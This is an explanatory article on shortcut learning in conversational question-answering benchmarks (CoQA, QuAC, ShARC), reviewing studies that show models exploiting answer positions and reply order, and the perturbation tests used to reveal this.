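# Shortcut learning in conversational question answering, and how to test for comprehension

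## Conversational question answering and what counts as a shortcut

Conversational question answering is a task in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. A system gets a text and a series of questions about it, and has to answer each question in light of the earlier ones. In conversation, people often ask questions that depend on what came before. For example, after learning who won an election, they might ask "By how much?" and expect the listener to understand that they mean the margin of victory.

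Computers have answered questions since the 1960s, when a system named BASEBALL let people query a database in a narrow range of ordinary sentences. In 2004, the organisers of TREC, a long-running evaluation of search technology, began to group questions into series about one person or event, although no question in a series referred to an earlier answer (Zamani, Trippas and colleagues, *Conversational Information Seeking*, 2023). The present form of the task dates from 2018, when three research groups published large collections of conversations about texts. Systems soon scored well on them, and since 2019 researchers have measured several shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without reading the text as intended.

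### The task

In *Conversational Machine Comprehension*, Gupta, Rawat and Yu (2020) define the task as answering the current question Qᵢ, given a passage P and the conversation history Q₁, A₁, …, Qᵢ₋₁, Aᵢ₋₁ (every earlier question with its answer). The answer Aᵢ is either a span, meaning a continuous stretch of words from P, or free text.

An invented passage reads: "Nora opened a bakery in Leeds in 2011. Her brother Tom lent her the money. Two people helped on the first day. Priya ran the till and Samuel carried the trays. By noon the shelves were empty." Someone who wants to know about the bakery asks, in order, "Who opened the bakery?" (Nora), "When?" (2011), "Who lent her the money?" (Tom), "Who helped on the first day?" (Priya) and "Who else?" (Samuel).

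Three of these five questions are follow-up questions, which depend on the conversation history for their meaning. "When?" is an example of ellipsis, because it omits the words "did Nora open the bakery" and the listener supplies them. The third question contains an anaphor, "her", which is a word that refers to something earlier. "Who else?" is harder than either, because the listener has to take the missing verb from the fourth question and "else" excludes the fourth answer.

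### Three datasets

Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) built *CoQA* by pairing workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Both workers saw the same passage, about 270 words from a children's story, a news article, a school English exam or one of four other kinds of text. One worker asked questions, and the other highlighted the text that supported each answer (the rationale) and edited it into a natural reply. The editing matters because some answers don't appear in the text, such as "three" when a passage names three visitors without giving the number. To discourage questioners from copying the passage, the interface flagged any word they used that appeared in it and suggested a paraphrase. The dataset has 127,000 questions in 8,000 conversations. The average question has 5.5 words and the average answer 2.7, and only 1.3% of the questions can't be answered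 from the passage.

In a sample of 150 CoQA questions, about half contained a pronoun or similar word referring back to the conversation, and another fifth depended on the conversation without containing such a word. To test how much of the history people need, Reddy and colleagues also varied how many earlier turns people could see when answering 300 questions of one or two words. People scored 19.9 out of 100 on word overlap with no history, 79.8 with the last question and answer, and 86.4 with the full history. So a system that relies heavily on the previous turn is, up to a point, doing what people do.

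Choi, He and colleagues (2018) hid the passage from the questioner in *QuAC*. The "student" saw only the title of a section from a Wikipedia article, usually about a person, and the article's opening paragraph. The "teacher" saw the whole section but could reply only by selecting a span of at most 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) or by marking the question as unanswerable. The teacher also signalled whether a line of questioning was worth pursuing. A conversation ended after twelve answered questions, after more than two unanswerable ones, or when either worker chose to stop.

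This yielded about 98,000 questions in 14,000 conversations, which differ considerably from CoQA's. Answers average almost 15 tokens, and the correct response to a fifth of the questions is "cannot answer." Because students cannot see the text, they often ask exploratory questions. In a sample of 100 questions, 54 asked for something other than a simple fact, and 11 were "anything else?" questions, such as "What other acting did he do?"

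In ShARC, the third dataset, the system may have to question the user before it can answer. Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading*, started from 948 snippets of rules on matters such as benefits and traffic law. In their leading example, a user who works for an employer in Canada asks whether to carry on paying National Insurance, the British social-security contribution. Under the rule, people carry on paying for the first 52 weeks abroad if their employer is outside the European Economic Area. Canada is outside it, but the user has not said how long they have been working abroad, so the system needs to ask "Have you been working abroad 52 weeks or less?" before it can decide.

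A ShARC system gets the rule text, the user's question, a description of the user's situation (the scenario) and any exchanges so far. It must respond "yes", "no", "irrelevant" or with a further question of its own. Saeidi and colleagues call these further questions "follow-up questions", but this report calls them "clarifying questions" to distinguish them from a user's follow-ups, such as "Who else?". To collect the data, annotators played the assistant while a program simulated the user by replying yes or no at random, since human repliers might have favoured "yes". Other annotators then filled in the branches that the random replies had missed, until each rule had a full tree of possible conversations. A final group wrote scenarios that settled some of the clarifying questions in advance. The finished dataset has 32,436 points at which a system must respond. ShARC scores systems on how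 accurately they choose among the four kinds of response and, for clarifying questions, on BLEU, a measure of similarity in wording.

Researchers still use all three datasets. For instance, *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering* (2025) applies prompted language models to ShARC. However, work that uses one of these datasets does not always involve conversation. *CHORD* (2026), a study of how to detect false statements by language models, uses CoQA but keeps only the first question about each story, so that near-duplicates do not end up in both training and test data. This is sensible for the study's purpose, but it removes all the follow-up questions.

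### Scoring an answer

CoQA and QuAC both take their main score, F1, from *SQuAD* (2016), a dataset of unconnected questions about Wikipedia passages. The scorer puts both answers into lower case, drops punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and counts the words that the system's answer shares with the human reference answer. Precision is the shared words as a fraction of the system's words. Recall is the shared words as a fraction of the reference's words. F1 combines the two:

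F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), usually multiplied by 100.

F1 measures word overlap, which usually goes along with correctness, but a wrong answer can score higher than a right one. Suppose the reference answer to "Who else?" is "Samuel carried the trays", and a system returns "Priya ran the till and Samuel carried the trays". Without articles, the reference has three words and the system's answer has seven, including all three from the reference. Precision is 3/7, recall is 3/3, and F1 is 60. Another system returns "Tom carried the trays", which names the wrong man but matches two of the reference's three words, so its precision and recall are both 2/3 and its F1 is 67. Such exceptions are mostly among longer answers, like those in QuAC.

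When a question has several reference answers, the scorer uses the best match. For QuAC questions that most annotators judged unanswerable, the system gets full marks if it also declines to answer and zero otherwise. Human answers, scored against each other, get 88.8 out of 100 on CoQA and 81.1 on QuAC. The measure is still used on newer systems, and *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score Llama and Gemma language models on QuAC.

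Whoever runs the test also has to decide what goes into the history. Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, set out the two options formally. Write M for the system and G₁, G₂, … for the correct, human-written answers. With a gold history the system computes

Aᵢ = M(P, Q₁, G₁, …, Qᵢ₋₁, Gᵢ₋₁, Qᵢ),

so it sees the correct earlier answers, whatever it replied itself. With a predicted history it computes

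Aᵢ = M(P, Q₁, A₁, …, Qᵢ₋₁, Aᵢ₋₁, Qᵢ),

and has to live with its own. The questions are the same pre-written ones in both cases. The standard CoQA and QuAC scores rest on gold histories.

The bakery example shows how gold and predicted histories differ. Suppose a system answers "Who helped on the first day?" with "Samuel", which is true. Under a gold history, the record replaces that answer with "Priya", so the system's reply doesn't affect the next question, and the right answer to "Who else?" is "Samuel" again. Under a predicted history, the record keeps "Samuel", so the sensible answer to "Who else?" is "Priya". The stored reference answer is still "Samuel", so the scorer marks "Priya" wrong, even though the system answered both questions sensibly.

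### How a system arrives at an answer

The typical system of 2018 to 2020 was a reader, a neural network trained on the dataset's own examples to select a span of the passage as its answer. *BERT* (2018) describes the version that became standard. The network takes in the question and the passage together and turns each passage token i into a list of numbers, Tᵢ, that reflects the token's surroundings. Training also produces two more lists, S for "start" and E for "end". The probability that the answer starts at token i is exp(S·Tᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(S·Tⱼ) over all tokens j, and the end probability is calculated the same way using E. The reader returns the span with the highest product of start and end probability, provided that the start does not come after the end. For "cannot answer", "yes" and "no", designers added artificial tokens to the passage for the reader to select. They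 supplied the conversation history in two main ways. Some placed earlier questions and answers in front of the current question, as in the BERT reader that Li and colleagues tested, which gets the last two turns this way. Others marked the passage words that had appeared in earlier answers, which gives the reader position information about where those answers lie in the passage.

A prompted language model needs no training on the dataset. It receives the whole input as one text and continues it, token by token, with an answer. For QuAC, the prompt in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) consists of the article's title, a background paragraph, the section's title and text, at least two earlier questions with their answers, and the current question. Because the model writes freely instead of choosing a span, the scoring also accepts phrases like "Not enough information" where QuAC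 has "cannot answer". *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA* (Alushi, Strich and colleagues, 2026) adds an instruction to prioritize the supplied text and the conversation and to avoid relying on internal knowledge, but this doesn't restrict what the model can write. A reader model can return only passage words and its few artificial tokens, whereas a language model can write anything, including information about a Wikipedia topic from its training.

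### Shortcuts and comprehension

The term "shortcut" comes from machine learning more broadly. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use it for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under different conditions. Their toy example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns to classify them by position, so it does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but falls to chance once the shapes move. Shape and position both fit the training labels, so the pictures alone did not show that the people who made them intended the network to use shape.

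In conversational question answering, a shortcut is a rule that gives correct answers on a benchmark without the reading the benchmark was meant to test. It relies on an accidental pattern and fails when that pattern is absent. Using the conversation history is not in itself a shortcut, because nobody can answer a question like "Who else?" without it. Comprehension here means answering from the content of the passage and the question, so that the answer changes when relevant content changes but not when only irrelevant details do. Whether understanding requires more than this is disputed, but comprehension in this sense can be tested.

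A correct answer to "Who else?" in the bakery conversation is weak evidence of comprehension, because systems can reach it by different methods. One that reads will work out that the question is about helpers on the first day, find two of them, and name the one that the conversation has not yet mentioned. Another might go to the previous answer, "Priya", and take the next name in the text. A third might use exclusion, which means choosing an answer because earlier answers have used up the other candidates. It would list everyone in the passage, remove Nora, Tom and Priya because they have already been answers, and return whoever remains. All three systems would answer "Samuel" and score 100.

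Some exclusion is perfectly legitimate here, since "else" does rule out Priya. Nothing in the question rules out Nora or Tom. Small edits to the sentence about the till bring the difference out, with the questions and the earlier answers left as they were:

| Sentence in the passage | Reading | Next name | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya ran the till and Samuel carried the trays. | Samuel | Samuel | Samuel |
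| Priya ran the till that Tom had bought, and Samuel carried the trays. | Samuel | Tom | Samuel |
| Priya ran the till and Tom carried the trays. Samuel, the landlord, stayed at home. | Tom | Tom | Samuel |

The first edit adds an irrelevant fact, and only the next-name rule gives the wrong answer. The second changes who helped, and only exclusion gives the wrong answer. Either edit alone would have detected only one of the two shortcuts, and a benchmark containing only passages like the original would have detected neither.

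## Looking for the answer next to the previous one

In the bakery conversation, each answer appears a little later in the passage than the one before it: Nora, 2011, Tom, Priya, Samuel. The widest gap, between Tom and Priya, is eleven words. A system that searched just after the previous answer would have only a few candidates to choose from each time.

Real conversations are less orderly, but they show the same tendency. In the QuAC paper, Choi and colleagues divided each passage into twelve equal chunks and recorded where the answers fell. The next answer was most often in the same chunk as the last one or in an adjacent chunk. Answers to early questions mostly came from the beginning of the passage, and answers to later questions from the end.

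One baseline tests how much location alone can achieve by ignoring the question. It uses counts from the training data to predict where the next answer will be, based on which chunk of the passage contained the previous one. This scored 31.8 F1, against 15.7 for a random sentence and 22.7 for always replying "cannot answer". The neural reader BiDAF++ reached 51.8 using the question and passage without the conversation history. Location is therefore a poor substitute for the question, but it narrows the search considerably.

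*An Empirical Study of Content Understanding in Conversational Question Answering* (Chiang, Ye and Chen, 2020) is the most thorough study of what models do with this regularity. Chiang and colleagues measured the distance in words between consecutive answers and found that it tends to be short in both QuAC and CoQA. In one of their QuAC examples, the questioner asks about Rawls's principles of justice, and the answer ends with the words "the Liberty Principle". The questioner then asks what the Liberty Principle is, and the answer begins one word later in the passage, after "which".

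### How a model learns where the earlier answers are

A model can exploit short distances between answers only if it can locate the earlier ones, and many designers made this easy. In BiDAF++, Choi and colleagues marked the passage words in earlier answers and supplied the number of the current turn. Marking one earlier answer raised the score from 51.8 to 59.9. In their first trials, putting earlier questions in front of the current one had not improved the score.

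FlowQA (Huang, Choi and Yih, 2018) passes on more of the conversation history. For every question, the model builds a list of numbers for each passage word, which reflects both the word's surroundings and the question. At the next question, a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) combines each word's new numbers with those from earlier questions. Huang and colleagues call this mechanism "flow". FlowQA also gives each passage word an extra bit, which is 1 if the word was part of an earlier answer and 0 otherwise.

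Marking a single earlier answer raised FlowQA's score on QuAC by 5.2 points, from 59.0 to 64.2, while removing the flow mechanism from the marked model lowered the score by only 2.1. On CoQA, marking the answer had the smaller effect, adding 1.2 points, while removing flow lowered the score by 3.7.

Huang and colleagues offered an innocent explanation for the difference. QuAC's exploratory questions often have several valid answers, and the meaning of the next question depends on which one the teacher chose. They also gave a simplified example from CoQA in which the answer depends on how far the conversation has progressed. The narrator of a story loses his father and takes in a stray cat. The answer to "What did he feel?" is "lonely" while the conversation is about the father's death, and "we saved each other" once it has moved on to events five years later. Even a careful reader needs to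 know which part of the story the conversation has reached, and marking the previous answer is one way to show this.

*BERT with History Answer Embedding for Conversational Question Answering* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) added a way to mark earlier answers in BERT's input. BERT represents each input token as the sum of three lists of numbers, one for the token itself, one for its place in the sequence and one for the part of the input it belongs to. The paper added a fourth list, which has two versions learned in training, one for tokens that appeared in earlier answers and one for all other tokens. This raised BERT's score on QuAC from 54.4 to 63.1.

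Placing the earlier questions and answers in front of the current question gave a score of 62.0, and placing only the answers there gave 61.8, so the earlier questions added almost nothing. The answers could help through what they say or where they appear in the passage, since QuAC answers are copied word for word from the passage and a model can locate them by matching the words.

In *Attentive History Selection for Conversational Question Answering* (2019), Qu, Yang and colleagues present a successor model that also marks which turn each answer came from. Such methods had the highest scores in the standard QuAC setting, but *On the Robustness of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering* (2022) found that they improve results far less when training data is scarce or the subject area is new.

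The network can learn the shortcut from these marks. Before the last bakery question, the most recent mark is on "Priya". Each word's representation reflects its surroundings, so the words near "Priya" carry a trace of the mark. In training, the correct answer has often been close to a marked word, so the network learns to give words near a mark higher start and end scores. To answer "Who else?", it then only has to find a name near "Priya". "Samuel" is four words away, so the network can select it without using the fourth question.

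The marks also show which words earlier answers have already used. In *Towards a more Robust Evaluation for Conversational Question Answering*, Siblini, Sayil and Kessaci (2021) falsely marked the correct answer as already given, and the score of BERT with history answer embedding fell from 63.4 to 41.7. The model may therefore use the marks partly to rule out earlier answers, not only to look near them.

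### Training on positions without the conversation

Chiang and colleagues asked whether a good score on these benchmarks requires any understanding of the conversation's content. They reasoned that if it does, a model that never sees that content should do badly. They tested FlowQA and a marked version of BERT on QuAC, and FlowQA and SDNet on CoQA. SDNet puts earlier questions and answers in front of the current question. It originally had no marks, so they added a one-number mark for the previous answer.

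All of these are trained reading comprehension models from 2018 and 2019. Prompted language models usually get no such marks, so the results don't carry over directly to today's systems.

In the condition that matters most, they removed the earlier questions and replaced the earlier answers in the passage with zeros, but left the marks that showed where those answers had been. They also trained models with no history at all. Elsewhere in the paper they report models that kept the text of the history but had no marks, which completes the comparison. The scores are F1 on the validation sets, averaged over three training runs:

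| Dataset | Model | No history | Text only | Positions only | Text and positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | FlowQA | 54.1 | 59.3 | 62.4 | 64.4 |
| QuAC | BERT | 55.3 | 58.0 | 62.2 | 63.6 |
| CoQA | FlowQA | 63.4 | 76.8 | 71.5 | 76.9 |
| CoQA | SDNet | 68.3 | 75.7 | 74.0 | 76.4 |

On QuAC, history is worth 10.3 points to FlowQA, and positions alone recover 8.3 of them. For BERT they recover 6.9 of 8.3. The text of the conversation is worth less than the positions to both models, and once a model has the positions, the text adds only 2.0 points for FlowQA and 1.4 for BERT. (BERT's "text" is rather thin here, because this version puts earlier questions in front of the current one but not earlier answers.)

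On CoQA, the text helps models more than the positions of previous answers do. Without the text, the positions add 8.1 points for FlowQA and 5.7 for SDNet, but they add less than a point when the model already has the text.

Chiang and colleagues conclude from these results that a higher score does not necessarily imply better understanding of the content. That seems right for QuAC, where a model without any of the words of the conversation so far can score within about two points of a model that has them all. A researcher who sees only the final score can't tell which model had the conversation.

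The position-only models may have been doing more than measuring distance. They still had the current question and the rest of the passage, and the words around a gap can reveal its topic. In the bakery passage, "____ ran the till and Samuel carried the trays" makes it fairly obvious that the conversation has turned to the helpers. Chiang and colleagues point out that QuAC answers are typically as long as a sentence, so BERT cannot reconstruct what the zeros replaced. But the model may not need the exact words if the neighbouring sentences establish the topic.

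A benchmark can also permit a shortcut that a particular model doesn't use. The full FlowQA has both text and positions, and its extra two points could come from reading the conversation properly or from mostly following the marked positions. To separate these possibilities, Chiang and colleagues kept the trained models fixed and changed the passages.

### The repeat attack

The "repeat attack" puts more distance between consecutive answers without changing what the passage means. In QuAC, where most answers are sentences, it inserts a second copy of each answer directly after the original. In CoQA, where answers are short, it copies the whole sentence that contains the answer. Only the original words are marked. The copies add no new statements, so the correct answers remain the same, and a model that finds answers by their content should be largely unaffected.

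One QuAC passage is about the actor Gary Oldman. The first question is "What was his resurgence or comeback role?", and the answer is a sentence about his return to prominence in 2004 as Sirius Black in the Harry Potter films. The next question is "Are there any other interesting aspects about this article?" In the original passage, the answer is the next sentence, which says that he played James Gordon in *Batman Begins* a year later. FlowQA and BERT both selected that sentence and scored 83.

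The attack placed a copy of the Sirius Black sentence between the two answers. The question asked for something *other* than what the conversation had covered, but both models returned the copy, repeating the previous answer, and their scores fell to 20 and 21. The copy was close to the last answer and, because it was unmarked, appeared unused. A model that chose a nearby sentence not yet used as an answer would therefore have made the same mistake.

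In a second example, the passage says that a man named Gardner thought research into the paranormal was like "tempting God". The question is whether he made another related statement. FlowQA again chose the copied text, and its score fell from 94 to 21. BERT replied that there was no answer, and its score fell from 100 to 0. Chiang and colleagues read through more of the errors and found that FlowQA picked the next stretch of text more consistently, while BERT tended to give implausible answers or none. They suggest that BERT had learned mainly to search near the previous answer and had few other ways to find the right one when the nearest sentence was wrong.

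Across the validation sets, the attack had these effects on F1:

| Dataset | Model | Original passages | Repeated text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | FlowQA | 64.4 | 53.3 | 11.1 |
| QuAC | FlowQA, trained without positions | 59.3 | 56.9 | 2.4 |
| QuAC | BERT | 63.6 | 55.3 | 8.3 |
| QuAC | BERT, trained without positions | 58.0 | 56.5 | 1.5 |
| CoQA | FlowQA | 76.9 | 72.0 | 4.9 |
| CoQA | FlowQA, trained without positions | 76.8 | 72.4 | 4.4 |
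| CoQA | SDNet | 76.4 | 71.8 | 4.6 |
| CoQA | SDNet, trained without positions | 75.7 | 70.9 | 4.8 |

On QuAC, the attack removed all of the full models' gains from using the history. FlowQA's score fell to 53.3, slightly below the 54.1 it reaches on ordinary passages without the history, and BERT's fell to 55.3, the same as its score without the history.

At least for QuAC, the oddness of the altered passages alone doesn't explain the drop in scores. The passages keep repeating themselves, unlike the ordinary Wikipedia text the models learned from, and this might confuse the models for reasons unrelated to position. But it should then have hurt the models trained without position marks about as much as the others, and they lost only 2.4 and 1.5 points on the same passages. Under attack, they outscored the models trained with marks, reversing the earlier ranking.

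On CoQA, the same comparison supports the objection. The models lost between 4.4 and 4.9 points whether or not they were trained with positions, and the loss was about equal for near and distant answers. Chiang and colleagues therefore say that the cause is unclear. Repetition itself may account for much of the loss.

Breaking the results down by distance also supports the reading that QuAC models were searching near the previous answer. Both models did best when the answer was close to the previous one, and the attack was more effective on those questions. Choi and colleagues found that people also agree with each other less as the distance grows, so some of the difficulty of distant answers is real. But their models' scores fell considerably faster than human agreement did.

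The other breakdown uses QuAC's annotations of which questions follow up on the previous one. These questions should depend most on understanding the conversation, and the attack lowered scores on them by twice as much as on the rest. FlowQA lost about 14.6 points on follow-ups and 7.2 on other questions, and BERT lost 11.0 and 5.5. On the original passages, both models had scored almost the same on the two groups, so an ordinary evaluation would not have shown the difference.

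Choi and colleagues had already seen a sign of this. Their version of BiDAF++ with previous answers marked matched average human performance 6 percentage points more often when the teacher had encouraged a follow-up than when the teacher had discouraged one. The version without history showed no such difference, which they attributed to its being unable to use the location of the previous answer.

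### Removing the text or the positions from a finished model

Chiang and colleagues also ran ablation tests on models trained with the full conversation history. In one, they masked the earlier answers with zeros at test time but kept the earlier questions and the position marks. For FlowQA, they also reset the memory that the flow mechanism had built up for the masked words, so that it could not pass on their content. FlowQA's score on QuAC fell only from 64.4 to 60.5, still well above its no-history score. They take this as a sign that FlowQA relies much more on the positions of earlier answers than on their meaning.

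BERT fell from 63.6 to 52.6 under the same mask, but much of that fall must come from unfamiliarity with zeros in the passage rather than dependence on the text of earlier answers. In the earlier experiment, the BERT trained on masked passages scored 62.2, even though it did not get the earlier questions either. Removing an input from a trained model can lower its score both because the model depends on that input and because the gap disturbs it, and the score alone does not separate the two effects.

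SDNet is a useful check on the method. Trained without positions, it scored 75.7 on CoQA without the mask and 75.6 with it, because it still received the text of the earlier answers before the question. FlowQA without positions did not receive that text, and its score fell from 76.8 to 68.2.

In the reverse test, they left the text alone and removed the marks:

| Dataset | Model | With positions | Positions removed at test time | Trained without positions |
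|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | FlowQA | 64.4 | 48.1 | 59.3 |
| QuAC | BERT | 63.6 | 54.9 | 58.0 |
| CoQA | FlowQA | 76.9 | 76.7 | 76.8 |
| CoQA | SDNet | 76.4 | 73.7 | 75.7 |

FlowQA's 48.1 on QuAC is 6.0 points worse than having no history. It is also 11.2 points worse than the 59.3 that FlowQA scored when trained without marks, although both models had the same information at test time. The model trained with marks could not make use of that information.

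Unfamiliarity probably also plays a part. During training, FlowQA gets a passage without marks at the start of a conversation, when the answer tends to be near the top. If it learned this pattern too, removing the marks in the middle of a conversation would make it look near the top when the answer is further down. That would still be a mistake about position, though a different one from failing to read the history.

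### Why CoQA models depend less on position

The same FlowQA design lost 16.3 points on QuAC when the marks were removed, but only 0.2 on CoQA, so its dependence on them can't be a fixed property of the architecture. Chiang and colleagues suggest that answer length explains the difference. In QuAC, the next sentence is often a complete answer. CoQA's answers are much shorter, so consecutive answers are farther apart relative to their length, and a model that has found the right part of the passage still has many short phrases to choose from.

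Models might also recognise short answers from the sentence that contains them, with little help from the rest of the passage. To test this, Chiang and colleagues shuffled the sentences of each CoQA passage. They used models trained on normal passages without the positions of previous answers marked, so that any drop in performance would not simply reflect misplaced marks. One of the stories is about a white kitten called Cotton who paints herself orange to look like her sisters. When shuffled, it opens with someone asking Cotton what she is doing and ends with the sentence that begins "Once upon a time".

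FlowQA scored 76.8 on the original passages and 71.7 on the shuffled ones, and SDNet went from 75.7 to 70.1. Both models kept more than nine tenths of their score after shuffling, so they were getting most of their answers from within single sentences. Some questions clearly need more than one sentence. In a shuffled story, a "she" may come before any mention of whom it refers to, and readers can no longer work out what happened first. Either CoQA has few questions of this kind, or the models were already failing many of them. A human score on the shuffled passages would help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't give one.

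A model's low dependence on the previous answer's position is weak evidence that it comprehends the passage. CoQA models used the conversation's text more than QuAC models did, but they could do well with little understanding of how the passage's sentences fit together.

### Why QuAC invites the shortcut

Chiang and colleagues trace QuAC's regularity partly to its "anything else?" questions, such as the Oldman question. Articles usually keep similar information together, so when someone asks for more, the next sentence or two is a sensible place to look.

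QuAC's many pronouns are less demanding than they look. A pronoun often refers to someone or something in the previous answer, and neighbouring sentences tend to be about the same people and things. In many conversations, "he" or "she" means the subject of the article throughout. A model can then answer correctly without working out whom the pronoun refers to, because it could hardly be anyone else.

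Chiang and colleagues also think the way the data was collected may have shortened the distances between successive answers. Choi and colleagues paid workers for each completed turn, at a rate that rose as the conversation went on, and threw out conversations with fewer than three questions and answers. Unanswerable questions could also cut a conversation short. Workers therefore had a financial incentive to ask questions that the text very likely answered, and staying close to what the teacher had just said was a safe way to do so. Chiang and colleagues doubt that people who really wanted information would behave the same way. Their account of the incentives is plausible, but they did not collect conversations under different rules to see whether the distances changed.

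Other benchmarks also reward attention to position, as QuAC does. Zamani and colleagues write that many benchmarks for conversational systems have only simple conversations with "strong local positional bias". *Look at the First Sentence* (2020) found a similar problem in models that answer single questions, which easily exploit positional cues when all the training answers come from the same position, such as the first sentence.

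Still, many QuAC questions don't continue the previous topic. Qu and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Mark Yatskar of 302 questions on 50 passages. He found that 35.4% of the questions moved to a new topic and another 5.6% returned to an earlier one. A new topic may well begin in the next sentence of the passage, where a search near the last answer would still find it. Returns to an earlier topic are harder for such a search. In a conversation about the singer Lorrie Morgan, the seventh question goes back to the subject of the first, her musical career in general, after several questions about her time leading a band.

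## Repeating earlier answers or choosing what they leave over

The content of earlier answers can also help a system guess the next one, regardless of where those answers appear in the passage. A system can repeat an earlier answer when the next one is likely to match it, or rule out used answers and choose from the rest when each is likely to occur only once. There are good measurements of repetition on ShARC, the dataset about rules, but there is less evidence on exclusion in conversation, and most of it is indirect.

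### Copying the user's last reply

Suppose a rule has two conditions and requires either both or just one of them, and a ShARC system asks about them in order until it knows the answer. In either case, the final answer is the same as the user's last reply. If the rule requires both, a "no" to the first question makes the answer no, a "yes" followed by a "no" also makes it no, and two yeses make it yes. If one condition is enough, "yes" gives yes, "no, yes" gives yes, and "no, no" gives no.

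A system that copies the last reply therefore doesn't need to know whether the rule means "and" or "or", which can be hard to tell. In a sample of 100 ShARC questions, Saeidi and colleagues found "or" rules in about 41% and "and" rules in about 27%. In 13% of cases, the conditions were in a bulleted list without a phrase such as "all of the following". One such rule grants Statutory Maternity Leave "if" the person is an employee and not a "worker", and "if" she gives her employer the correct notice. Readers have to infer from the meaning that she must meet both conditions.

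Copying works because the questions stop as soon as the answer is clear. It breaks down if the replies come in another order:

| Replies about A, then B | Answer if both are required | Answer if either is enough | Last reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, no | no | yes | no |
| no, yes | no | yes | yes |

When both conditions are required, the replies "yes, no" and "no, yes" both mean the answer is no, so copying the last reply fails on "no, yes". When either condition is enough, both mean the answer is yes, and copying fails on "yes, no". ShARC conversations tend to lack the orders on which copying fails, because the first reply would have ended the questioning.

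Verma, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Conversational QA*, found that copying the user's last reply gives the correct final answer in 74.6% of the training cases where that answer is yes or no. Rules with exceptions probably explain some of the cases where copying fails. For example, if people can apply unless they have already claimed, a user who replies "no" to "Have you already claimed?" should get a final answer of "yes".

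### A program built from four patterns

Verma and colleagues found three more patterns in ShARC. The more clarifying questions a system has asked, the less likely the correct response is to be another one, because a rule has a limited number of conditions. When the correct response is a question about a listed condition, it concerns the first condition not yet asked about in 62.8% of cases. When there is no scenario and no conversation so far, the correct response is "irrelevant" in 66.67% of cases.

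They then wrote a program that exploits these patterns without any training:

1. If there is no scenario, no conversation so far and little word overlap between the question and the rule, it answers "irrelevant".
2. Otherwise, if the rule has more conditions than the number of questions already asked, it asks about the next condition. It does this by putting "Are you" in front of the condition and a question mark after it.
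3. Otherwise, it repeats the user's last reply.

The program asks some silly questions. If a rule requires both conditions and the user says no to the first, the program still asks about the second. For a ShARC rule that lists goods people can sell to a charity without charging value-added tax, it would ask, "Are you equipment for making 'talking' books and newspapers?"

Even so, the program came close to the trained models. On the development set, its micro accuracy (the share of cases in which it chose the right kind of response) was 63.74. BERT-QA scored 68.63, BiSon scored 65.95, and E3, which extracts the conditions from the rule and checks which ones the conversation has settled, scored 67.63. On macro accuracy, which weights the four kinds of response equally, the program beat BiSon by 71.25 to 70.79.

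It also had the highest BLEU score of the four for question wording, at 47.57. Its tax question differs from the reference, "Is it equipment for making 'talking' books and newspapers?", only in the first two words. A question about lifeboats, from the same list, would have been just as useful but would have scored badly, because the reference questions usually follow the order of the rule.

Verma and colleagues also found that the official BLEU score ignores cases where a system should have asked a question but didn't. A system could therefore score 100 by asking one perfect question in the whole test. When they accepted alternative questions and penalised missing ones, BiSon scored 14.25 and the program scored 36.90.

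A program that uses only these patterns comes fairly close to the performance of the 2019 models, but none of these systems was close to human performance. Saeidi and colleagues estimated that people choose correctly between "yes", "no" and a further question 93.9% of the time.

### Changing the order of the conversation

The trained models could have scored similarly to the program without using the same patterns. To test whether they used them, Verma and colleagues gave each conversation with more than one exchange a 50% chance of having its exchanges shuffled, which changed 468 of the 2,270 development cases. Shuffling didn't alter the conditions or the replies to them, so the correct responses stayed the same.

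| System | Original conversations | Some conversations shuffled | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 63.74 | 58.46 | 5.28 |
| BERT-QA | 68.63 | 63.39 | 5.24 |
| E3 | 67.63 | 63.52 | 4.11 |
| BiSon | 65.95 | 61.45 | 4.50 |

These losses look small because four fifths of the cases were unchanged. If the whole loss came from the 468 shuffled cases, accuracy on those fell by about 25 points for BERT-QA, 20 for E3 and 22 for BiSon.

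The program's loss is a useful check on the test because it must come entirely from copying the last reply. Shuffling doesn't change how many questions the program has asked, so it still asks and stops at the same points, and only the last reply differs. BERT-QA lost almost exactly as much, as we would expect if it also relied heavily on the last reply.

The lower scores may also have another cause, because shuffling creates conversations that would hardly ever happen, such as one in which the user fails a required condition and the system goes on to ask about the next. Verma and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a mismatch between training and test data can lower scores by itself. A model that had learned to combine the replies properly might still score worse on an order it had never seen. The experiment shows that the models are sensitive to an order that should make no difference,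 but not how much of the loss comes from copying.

### Retraining on modified conversations

Verma and colleagues also built ShARC-Mod, a version of the dataset with weaker patterns. For cases that fitted a pattern, they randomly chose whether to keep the original or change it. The changes included shuffling the conversation, shuffling the conditions in the rule, doing both, or adding a random scenario to a case whose answer was "irrelevant". They altered nearly half of the training cases and then retrained the models. The micro accuracies were:

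| Model trained on ShARC-Mod | Original test cases | Some conversations shuffled | ShARC-Mod test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-QA | 66.52 | 66.26 | 66.04 |
| E3 | 62.86 | 63.22 | 62.56 |
| BiSon | 57.31 | 57.00 | 56.61 |

Each model now performed about equally well on all three sets. Verma and colleagues conclude that models learn better from the modified data, but only BERT-QA's accuracy clearly supports this. It scored 2.9 points higher on the shuffled set than the version trained on the original data, and 2.1 points lower on the original set. E3 did no better on the shuffled set and lost 4.8 points on the original. BiSon got worse on both. The program now beat both E3 and BiSon on the original cases.

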